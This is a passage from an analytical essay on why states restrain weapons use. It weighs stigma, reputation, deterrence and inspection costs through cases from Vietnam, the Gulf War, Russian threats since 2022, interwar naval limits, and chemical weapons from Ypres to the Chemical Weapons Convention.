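The United States lost the Vietnam War to a state without nuclear weapons and never used its own. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with that decision. Small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, and he thought using them might have killed fewer people than the war did.

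President Johnson's officials and advisers repeatedly refused to consider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1964 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said he could not imagine a case for using them. A 1967 White House memo listed seven ways to speed up the war and called the last, using small nuclear weapons to make a wasteland in southern North Vietnam, "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen dismissed nuclear use, apparently without discussion. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist who wanted to use small nuclear weapons in the war, recalled that anyone in the Pentagon who thought seriously about it risked trouble.

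The one exception came early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the marines at Khe Sanh and General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Washington quickly closed the group for fear of a leak. Rumours spread anyway, and the public outcry forced the government to deny them vehemently.

President Nixon, who took office in 1969, seems to have had few scruples about nuclear weapons. His staff's plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, Operation Duck Hook, included possible nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that he would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept their use secret, so the stigma constrained him through other people's disapproval.

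A rival explanation is that American officials feared that invading North Vietnam or using nuclear weapons there would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson in 1965 that nuclear strikes on China would create pressure for Soviet involvement and expose the United States to a charge of racism. There were also military doubts. A secret 1967 study by four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, found that the weapons would bring little decisive advantage and that American bases would be highly vulnerable if the enemy obtained some.

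Thirty years later McNamara denied that world opinion had played any part. He said nuclear use had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. If both were true, we can't tell from his restraint whether he would have followed the military or the moral reason had the two conflicted.

### The Gulf War of 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait, it had the world's fourth-largest army but no nuclear weapons. Troops massed in open desert are close to an ideal target for a small nuclear weapon, yet top US officials hardly discussed using one. When the defense secretary asked about the option, Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said that "we just don't do things like that", which is close to a textbook case of a norm shaping identity.

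The best evidence for the stigma view is that President George H. W. Bush privately decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. In public, his administration kept the threat deliberately vague. Leaders who only wanted to appear scrupulous would have publicly ruled out nuclear use while privately keeping the option open.

The obvious alternative explanation is that the United States was going to win anyway. Powell also recalled in his memoirs that seriously damaging one dispersed armoured division would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Tannenwald agrees that the Americans did not need nuclear weapons, but asks why they would use them only if needed. An army does not usually leave its artillery unused just because bombs could do the job. She argues that armies treat nuclear weapons as a last resort because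 people have already stigmatised them. This is a fair point, but fear of encouraging other states to use nuclear weapons would also make them a last resort.

Tannenwald also found that a stigma on one weapon can make others look acceptable by comparison. Officials reassured one another that conventional weapons could do as much damage as nuclear weapons without raising the same moral objections. American-led forces used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. The forces also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died of disease and lack of clean water.

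### What Americans tell pollsters

Survey researchers have tested whether ordinary people share the taboo. Press, Sagan and Valentino (*Atomic Aversion*, 2013) asked a sample of Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory in Syria, varying the chance that each would destroy it. When the chances were equal, only about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly that other states might follow the example and attack the United States or its allies. Daryl Press told Pacific Standard that the team had expected to find a strong aversion (*How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*).

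Sagan and Valentino (2017) raised the stakes in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. The president can invade, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. The polling firm YouGov surveyed three groups of Americans, giving each a different version of the air strike.

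| Air strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | almost half |

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the exact percentages, and Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* gives the final row of the table. With the death toll held at 100,000, support was about 11 points lower for a nuclear strike than for a conventional one. That difference shows an aversion to the weapon itself, but a majority still supported the nuclear strike.

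Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president went ahead with the strike. About 60 per cent said they would, even with 2 million dead. Some people who would not have chosen the strike were therefore willing to accept it, which matters because presidents act before the public can respond. In a Stanford University (2017) news report, Sagan called public support for sparing civilians shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war.

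Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), and found that military effectiveness raised support for nuclear use in all four countries.

All these respondents read about invented wars. *The Trump Taboo Test* (Gelpi and Assaf 2020) objects that such scenarios leave out real political stakes, and reports an experiment run before the 2016 election using Donald Trump's actual statements. People in a real crisis would also hear from both critics and supporters of nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, the Stanford centre CISAC's own account, describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino gave Americans competing arguments about nuclear use. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. The warning about setting a precedent still reduced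 support, while legal and moral arguments did much less.

These results fit Sagan's older view that non-use is a tradition based on prudence rather than a taboo. T. V. Paul has a related account that centres on reputation. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a taboo and felt obliged not to use nuclear weapons. She could add that polls of the public don't measure what holds a government back. Presidents decide whether to order a nuclear strike after hearing from advisers, lawyers and allies, all of whom may make a nuclear option hard to propose.

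This reply works for McNamara, who held his own convictions, but less well for Nixon or Dulles, who were afraid of what the public would say. Tannenwald lists domestic opinion among the ways the taboo restrained leaders. If most Americans would accept a nuclear strike that saved soldiers, a president like Nixon has less to fear. Polls may understate the outcry a strike would cause, since a rumour about Khe Sanh was enough to cause one. But they suggest that the taboo now depends more on officials than it did in the 1950s, when most Americans came to oppose first use before their leaders did.

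### Russian threats since 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. In September he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later, when he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, he said that the United States had set a precedent by using nuclear weapons against Japan. In November 2024 he approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons to include a conventional attack that critically threatened its sovereignty.

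China and India, which had refused to join Western sanctions, objected to nuclear use. In October 2022 India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to it. In November China's president, Xi Jinping, called on other countries to oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Later that month the G20, which includes Russia, declared both "inadmissible". William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in December that he thought Chinese and Indian concerns were having an impact on Moscow.

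Governments willing to live with Russia's invasion of Ukraine would not accept a nuclear strike. Stigma may be part of the reason, but they also had practical concerns. A Russian strike might have led Japan or South Korea to seek nuclear weapons, which China would strongly oppose. Russia had its own reasons not to strike, since Washington had warned of catastrophic consequences and a small nuclear weapon might not have achieved much against dispersed Ukrainian troops.

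The norm against making nuclear threats looks badly damaged, but the evidence that the norm against use has weakened is less clear. The Norwegian Nobel Committee described the taboo as "under pressure" in 2024, when it gave the peace prize to Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings. Tannenwald had predicted in 2005 that the taboo would suffer if nuclear states relied on threats or found new roles for their weapons, and Russia has done both. But even Russia's friends objected to the threats, and Putin did not carry them out.

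### Telling stigma from fear

The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the Gulf War, although neither enemy had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. This suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation does not fully explain non-use. It does not prove that stigma was responsible, because leaders may also fear a wider conventional war, the loss of allies or a dangerous precedent.

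In 1965 the weapons physicist Cohen came close to testing the stigma view. He described to State Department planners some imaginary weapons that used a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives, so that the target would suffer no nuclear effects. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all, and the damage at the target cannot have been the reason. But Schelling's account of the nuclear line would predict the same answer, since a planner who feels no disgust might still refuse to blur an obvious limit.

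Secret planning records offer a better test. If officials hold back because they fear retaliation, the records should show them studying the nuclear option, estimating the enemy's response and rejecting the option as too risky. They should also become more willing to use nuclear weapons when the risk falls. Officials who have internalised a taboo would instead refuse to study the option, or reject it even when the analysis is favourable and they expect no punishment. Bush's private decision in 1990 fits the taboo pattern better than Eisenhower's 1953 plan does, although Bush gave up little because he expected to win without nuclear weapons. The evidence would be stronger if a leader had refused to use them while losing badly to an enemy that could not retaliate.

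A nuclear attack would be another test. If restraint rests only on reciprocity, other states should feel free to use nuclear weapons once one state has. If it rests on stigma, they should condemn the attacker and still hold back, even where they could use the weapons safely. Tannenwald thinks the taboo might survive such an attack but admits that it is more fragile than the taboo on incest, which survives many violations.

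Most of the evidence is also American. Tannenwald acknowledges that such a norm may work more easily in an open democracy. The historian Avner Cohen found that Israeli leaders in the wars of 1967 and 1973 had moral as well as practical reasons for being reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but Israel is a democracy too. Russian records from the autumn of 2022 would be more revealing. They might show that Putin's generals thought a nuclear strike useless, that he feared an American attack, or that he worried about losing China and India. Only the last would support Tannenwald, and even then Putin, like Nixon, might have been responding to a taboo he did not share.

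## The interest view: limits follow military value and the cost of inspection

Nixon seems to have feared a taboo he did not share. Sceptics suspect that most governments are like him. They think states give up a weapon when using it would do them more harm than good, and describe the decision in moral terms later.

States have military reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike could contaminate land the attacker wanted to keep, spread fallout over its allies and demoralise its own troops. The political scientist T. V. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, adds that many limited wars have aims that nuclear weapons cannot achieve. An attacker has even less to gain if the enemy can strike back. A government with no use for a weapon loses nothing by calling it barbaric, and may embarrass a rival that does want it.

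Promises often follow military strength in the same way. The Soviet Union, with its huge conventional army, pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia, with a much weaker army, had dropped the pledge by 1995, although Paul attributed this mainly to domestic politics.

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states negotiate treaties for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits that description well, since it let the superpowers keep their nuclear arsenals while most other states gave up the option of having their own.

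### Reputation and the tradition of non-use

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), Paul concludes that battlefield reasons cannot fully explain nuclear restraint, because it has lasted through every war while military circumstances have varied. He attributes it mainly to reputation. A nuclear attack would make a government look reckless, alarm other states about its intentions and set a precedent. Fear of these consequences deters nuclear states from using the weapons, even against enemies who cannot retaliate. As in Schelling's account, restraint then grows stronger with practice, until states feel some obligation to continue what Paul calls a tradition.

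The great powers had good reason to encourage the non-use of nuclear weapons. If they used them against countries that had none, other countries would want their own. Paul therefore calls non-use a partly "invented tradition", which helped make the great powers' nuclear monopoly look legitimate. He gives morality a smaller role. In his account, the anti-nuclear campaigns increased the damage that using nuclear weapons would do to a state's reputation, and officials gradually came to see restraint as what responsible states do.

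In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), Paul objects to calling the non-use of nuclear weapons a taboo, because nuclear states still plan for using them. Tannenwald concedes that they do, so the disagreement is partly about the word. But Paul also expects states to break the tradition if circumstances are pressing enough.

Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973 even though, by one account, Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons and Egypt had none. Paul reports that Egyptian leaders did not expect Israel to use them over the Sinai, which it had occupied in 1967, unless Tel Aviv came under attack or the Israeli heartland was in grave danger, so they planned a short war close to the Suez Canal. Argentina's leaders likewise assumed in 1982 that Britain would not provoke the world's anger by using nuclear weapons over the remote Falkland Islands.

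In this early article, Paul still called the restraint a "taboo" and presented both attacks as evidence that weaker states relied on it. They did rely on it, but the Egyptians evidently thought it would last only while the stakes were low, which fits a tradition better than a taboo.

### Why enemies don't simply inspect each other

Reputation may stop a state from using a weapon, but it doesn't explain why states so rarely agree to stop building them. Two rivals that cut their forces equally would be about as safe as before and considerably richer. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) praises Gray's work and claims that a century of American idealism about treaties has predictably left the United States worse off.

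Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think that hostility alone does not explain why arms control fails. If each side could see everything the other did, a state that cheated would face the same response as one that armed openly. Even bitter enemies would then do better with a deal that saved them the cost of an arms race.

The difficulty is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Let *m* be the probability that the monitoring state detects a secret programme in a given period. A deal must meet two conditions:

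- **Transparency:** *m* ≥ *m*<sub>min</sub>, the lowest level that deters cheating.
- **Security:** *m* ≤ *m*<sub>max</sub>, the highest level at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

If *m*<sub>min</sub> is greater than *m*<sub>max</sub>, no level of inspection will work.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a secret programme costs 2, has a 10 per cent chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds, so cheating has an expected gain of 8. Under the deal, the state also receives benefits worth 20, such as relief from sanctions. It loses them if the programme succeeds, since the new weapon soon becomes known, or if the programme fails but the other side detects it, which happens to a failed programme with probability *m*. To deter cheating, the chance of losing the benefits must be at least 8/20, or 40 per cent.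 That requires 0.1 + 0.9*m* ≥ 0.4, so *m* must be at least a third. If inspections become too dangerous once *m* exceeds 60 per cent, a deal can work with any *m* between a third and 60 per cent.

Now suppose the state has better weapons scientists, who raise the chance of success to 20 per cent. The expected gain from cheating rises to 18, and *m* must be at least 87.5 per cent. The safe maximum is still 60 per cent, so there can be no deal, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

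Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough information to check compliance without inspectors. How much information is enough depends on how much a breach would matter. Ten hidden warheads would transform the balance between two states that were supposed to have none, but would matter much less if each already had a hundred. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a cap of 100 warheads to need less monitoring than a complete ban. Schelling's argument supports a limit of zero instead, because both sides can recognise zero more easily than 100.

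### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding something.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Captured tapes record Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections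 would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

This explains the obstruction convincingly. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured Washington and prevented the 2003 war, which is much less certain. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered a presidential palace within days and found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded the following March. Although Iraq's cooperation was still incomplete, removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and it isn't clear that any inspection report would have changed that.

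Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

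In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 had narrower inspections. For one missile factory, American officials had devised a sensor that would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman see this as a case in which better-designed inspections made a deal possible. But Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power by then, which may help explain the deal.

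### When civilian and military technology overlap

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to examine which technologies make the trade-off worse. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may learn a good deal about its other weapons and trade secrets.

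| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | They are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Modest prospects. Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects. Warships: agreements that states checked through their own intelligence | Worst prospects, or a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: talks but no agreement |

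Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies. Some changed categories over time, which gave 29 episodes. They judged that 23 of these strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because "modest prospects" fits both success and failure. The 1968 nuclear treaty and the failed 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers therefore both count as strong support. Motor vehicles count too, although Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to limit them.

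Changes over time are better evidence. In the 1960s, satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence agencies were confident that they could spot a Soviet weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans refused. Hostility between the two governments can't fully explain why those talks stalled, because in June 1979 they signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles.

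The two theories differ over why missile limits succeeded in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had become easier to recognise, because the superpowers moved them into underground silos while space rockets still used large launch pads. They also place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onward, which suggests that autonomous weapons would be hard to inspect.

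### Limits without inspectors and restraint at a price

One objection is that states have kept many limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe find eight technologies with such limits, and reply that outsiders could recognise the weapons without entering a factory or base. They add that the Geneva Protocol banned only the most visible activity, the use of gas and germs in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain because it bans a technology in the dead zone without inspections, though they call it a flawed agreement.

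Ease of monitoring also doesn't explain why states want a limit. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we first have to ask when adversaries are willing to negotiate at all. Battleships, for example, were as easy to count in 1936 as in 1922, but Japan no longer accepted the limits in the interwar naval treaties. Today no treaty limits aircraft carriers, although anyone with a satellite can count them.

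States have also held back from using nuclear weapons when doing so might have helped them. Paul cites the American failure in Vietnam, the Soviet failure in Afghanistan and China's 1979 war with Vietnam. But he argues that the superpowers may also have feared a wider nuclear confrontation and the loss of support among smaller states.

These were real interests, but a theory that counts reputation as an interest can explain almost any act of restraint. It also has to explain why other countries would think badly of the attacker. Some would fear for their own safety, but others would think the attack was wrong. Paul accepts that moral beliefs affect reputation, so his account still depends on a stigma, even if the leader who holds back does not share it. Armed forces also do not always see their interests clearly. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributed restraint in using gas in the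 Second World War to military culture.

### What each view predicts

| | Obvious lines | Stigma | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which weapons do states limit?** | Those that a simple line separates from other weapons | Those that people find shameful, even if they are useful | Those that add little, invite retaliation or are safe to monitor |
| **Is zero easier to keep than a number?** | Yes, because both sides can recognise it | Usually, because any use is shameful | Not always, because a small breach of a ban may matter more |
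| **What if monitoring improves?** | Little changes if the line was already clear | Little changes | States can agree on limits they previously rejected |
| **What if the weapon becomes more useful?** | The limit holds while states fear they could not find another | Leaders who have internalised the norm still refuse | The limit weakens, and moral objections fade later |
| **What if a state could cheat in secret?** | It may be tempted, since a hidden breach leaves the shared line in place | Leaders who have internalised the norm still refuse | It cheats if the gain is large enough |
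| **What if one state openly breaks the limit?** | Restraint may collapse until states find another obvious line | Others condemn the breach and still hold back | Others copy it if it worked and cost little |
| **When does moral condemnation appear?** | At any time, since the line does not depend on it | Before restraint becomes reliable | After states lose interest in the weapon |

Paul's account of the tradition falls between the stigma and interest views. On his account, leaders should be more tempted by a secret breach than by an open one, because a secret breach would not harm their state's reputation. After an open breach, other states would watch how much the attacker's reputation suffered before deciding whether to break the tradition too.

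## Does the limit have to be zero? Chemical weapons

The three views mostly have to explain restraint in the nuclear case, but the record on gas is more varied. Governments restricted gas before any army had a working gas weapon, used it anyway in the First World War, banned it again, and then largely kept it out of the Second. Some have used it since. Governments have also argued for decades about whether the ban covers tear gas and weedkillers, because the boundary of "no gas" is unclear.

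### From The Hague to Ypres

The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles made solely to spread gas, so it did not apply to shells that also scattered shrapnel or to gas cylinders. Germany used both gaps. In October 1914, its artillery fired shells containing both shrapnel balls and an irritant powder at Neuve-Chapelle. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches. France had already issued tear-gas cartridges to some of its soldiers. Germany's legal excuse was weak, because the Hague rules of 1907 also forbade poison.

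*Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988) recounts how quickly the rest of the limit collapsed. The chlorine opened a four-mile gap in the line, and by September the Allies were also using it. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and soaks through clothing, so a mask was no longer enough. The British suffered about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas and more than 160,000 in the 16 months after it, so the monthly rate rose from roughly 740 to 10,000.

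Ypres is weak evidence that a partial ban invites evasion. Germany used gas because it wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches, and both sides later fired gas shells that the declaration plainly covered. Better drafting would have removed an excuse, but Germany would still have had the same reason to use gas.

### The Geneva Protocol

In 1922 five powers drafted a treaty against gas, but it failed because France objected to an article on submarines. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". About 30 governments reserved the right to use gas if attacked with it, so for them the ban covered only first use. The Protocol had no inspectors or penalties, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

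A ban on first use can still work as a limit of zero between two enemies that both have gas, since neither may use it first. It offers much less to a country with no gas of its own. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, its aircraft flew in groups of 9 to 15 and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers, civilians, cattle and rivers. Both countries had accepted the Protocol. Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937, and by 1939 the Chinese claimed 886 instances. The League of Nations gave neither victim effective help. Weekly quotes the bleak view that "no gas" had come to mean a limited amount of gas, provided there was no threat of escalation.

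### Why the European armies held back

In 1939 most governments expected gas to fall on their cities. Britain had issued 38 million gas masks to civilians, and by 1945 the warring states had prepared more than half a million tons of chemical weapons. Yet the main European enemies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield. (Germany murdered more than a million people in gas chambers, so Hitler's supposed personal horror of gas, which he had experienced as a soldier, explains very little.)

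The simplest explanation is mutual deterrence, in which each side feared that the other would reply in kind. Weekly thinks this fear did more than the Protocol.

The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on an inherited stigma. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he points out that people have denounced many new weapons, including firearms and submarines, and then got used to them. Gas was unusual because diplomats had condemned it before armies could make it ordinary. Later negotiators could then write as if the matter were settled. The failed treaty of 1922 described gas warfare as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", although most of that world had been using gas four years earlier. Price argues that leaders treated gas as a separate step, with its own fears of retaliation, only because people had already set it apart. He doesn't claim that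 shame alone stopped anyone from using it.

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to restrict all three between the wars, but only the limit on gas held. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about how it ought to fight. The British air force had built its identity around the bomber, and German submariners wanted to sink merchant ships. But armies mostly regarded gas as a nuisance that contaminated ground and slowed an advance. They neglected it, so a politician who wanted to use gas found few officers keen to help.

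Britain came close to using gas first. In June 1940, with a German invasion likely, the head of the army, General Sir John Dill, proposed spraying gas on German troops as they landed. One of his staff objected that Britain would throw away its moral advantage. The government prepared to do it anyway, although British stocks were small and Germany could have retaliated with gas. Neither shame nor fear of retaliation seemed likely to stop Britain from using gas if its survival was at stake.

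Four years later Winston Churchill wanted his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. He dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. The chiefs advised that gas would bring little advantage and that Germany would retaliate against British civilians. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The episode fits all three explanations. The parsons represented the stigma, the chiefs did not want the weapon, and their stated reasons included retaliation.

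Germany's decision not to use nerve agents is harder to explain by deterrence, because the Allies had nothing comparable. German chemists discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, and by early 1942 Germany had a factory capable of making 3,000 tons of nerve agent a month. The Allies learned of these agents only in April 1945. But German experts reportedly warned Hitler that the Allies probably had them too, so a mistaken belief may have helped deter him. By 1944, Allied bombers could also do far more damage to German cities than German aircraft could do in return.

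Legro's comparison with bombing is the best evidence that the restraint on gas depended on more than deterrence. Both sides could retaliate against cities, yet both still bombed them. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and British aircraft attacked Berlin the next night. At Anzio in Italy in 1944, a German shell hit an American gas dump and the fumes drifted towards the German lines. The American commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and both sides continued to refrain from using gas.

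Schelling could explain the contrast by how clear each limit was. The limit on bombing allowed attacks on military targets in towns, so a stray bomb looked like a change of policy. A single cloud of gas after years without any looked like an accident. Legro could reply that the British air force wanted to bomb Germany, while nobody at Anzio wanted a gas war. The two incidents alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

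Legro's theory has a weakness too. Armies may have disliked gas partly because the public had condemned it and governments had spent little on it. In that case, the stigma worked partly through military culture.

### Marshall's proposal

On 29 May 1945 General George Marshall, head of the US Army, suggested using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance on outlying islands. According to an official's record of the meeting, he thought mustard gas might sicken the defenders while American troops kept their distance. He considered it no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and did not propose using it on dense populations.

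Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses the proposal to show how a taboo can stop restraining a conscientious person. A general has a duty to avoid gas and a duty to protect his soldiers. When they conflict, he may come to see breaking the taboo as a tragic necessity. Dolan argues that whether the state then breaks it may depend on how far other leaders and the wider society see the same conflict. The war ended in August before the United States had used gas.

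Marshall was proposing the kind of "some gas" rule that Schelling thought enemies could not agree on, with limits on the place, the target and the agent. But he did not need Japan to recognise those limits, because Japan could do little to retaliate. The timing also supports the deterrence view, because Germany had surrendered three weeks earlier and gas in the Pacific could no longer provoke gas attacks on London.

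Many people don't judge weapons the way Marshall did when he made the comparison with flamethrowers, though his reasoning is logical enough. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers showed Americans hypothetical military strikes and randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Expected civilian deaths had the strongest effect on support, but the type of weapon still mattered a good deal when the other features stayed the same. This is what Price would expect, although the experiment cannot show how Americans felt in 1945.

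| | Stigma | Military culture | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy and Japan gassed enemies who could not reply** | Fits only if the stigma protected some peoples less than others | Explains little, unless their forces liked gas more | Fits well |
| **Britain prepared to gas invaders in 1940** | Fits poorly | Fits poorly, since the head of the army proposed it | Fits poorly, since Germany could have replied |
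| **Germany held back its nerve agents** | Explains little about a government that gassed prisoners | Fits | Fits, if Germany overestimated the Allies |
| **British chiefs resisted Churchill in 1944** | Fits in part | Fits | Fits |
| **The United States did not gas Japan in 1945** | Fits, but the war soon ended | Fits poorly, since the head of the army proposed it | Fits poorly after Germany's surrender |

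Deterrence was probably the main reason for restraint in Europe, though armies there also had little wish to use gas. It is also the simplest explanation for why Ethiopia and China were attacked with gas and Britain and Germany were not. The stigma Price describes better explains why gas was treated as a separate question at all. His best case of restraint is the United States in the summer of 1945, which covers only a few months.

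### Tear gas and weedkiller in Vietnam

In the 1960s American forces in Vietnam used large amounts of CS, a tear gas. Officials at first compared this to police work and said tear gas could separate fighters from civilians without killing anyone. Troops soon used it to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels into the open, where guns and aircraft could kill them. Between 1962 and 1971 American aircraft also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide on forests and crops.

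Whether the Geneva Protocol covered these chemicals depended partly on one word. The English text bans "other gases", which might mean any gas, but the equally valid French text says *similaires*, which might mean only gases similar to the poisonous ones. Britain stated in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but announced in 1970 that it did not cover CS, a type of tear gas. The United States, which was not yet a party, argued that states were very unlikely to have banned in war the same chemicals their police used at home.

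Most governments disagreed. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered any chemical used in war for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced the first use of tear gas, except in defensive operations to save lives, such as rescuing a downed pilot.

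There is a serious case for the American position, since someone hiding in a cave with a family would much rather face tear gas than a grenade. But soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot analyse it, and if they think it is deadly they may retaliate with lethal gas. This danger went largely untested in Vietnam, because North Vietnam had no substantial stock of lethal gas to retaliate with and the United States did not go on to use its own nerve agents. But the use of tear gas expanded well beyond the humane purpose that officials first gave for it.

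### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled most of the argument about tear gas by allowing some uses and banning others. States may keep riot control agents such as tear gas, whose irritating or disabling effects soon wear off, for law enforcement, but they may not use them "as a method of warfare".

This follows the logic of the whole treaty. Under its general-purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical attack or policing, and holds types and quantities that match that purpose. A city can lawfully use chlorine to clean its water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if soldiers put it in a bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention uses the same approach.

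A list of named poisons would be easier to apply, but chemists could evade it by inventing a new poison. The Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in secret, were not on the Convention's lists in 2018, when someone used one in Salisbury, England. The attack still broke the treaty because of its purpose. Member states added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

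So the Convention's limit of zero applies to hostile purposes, not to the chemicals themselves. This makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector can weigh a drum of chlorine but cannot see what its owner intends to do with it. The rule about types and quantities helps, since a government would struggle to explain artillery shells full of tear gas as police equipment.

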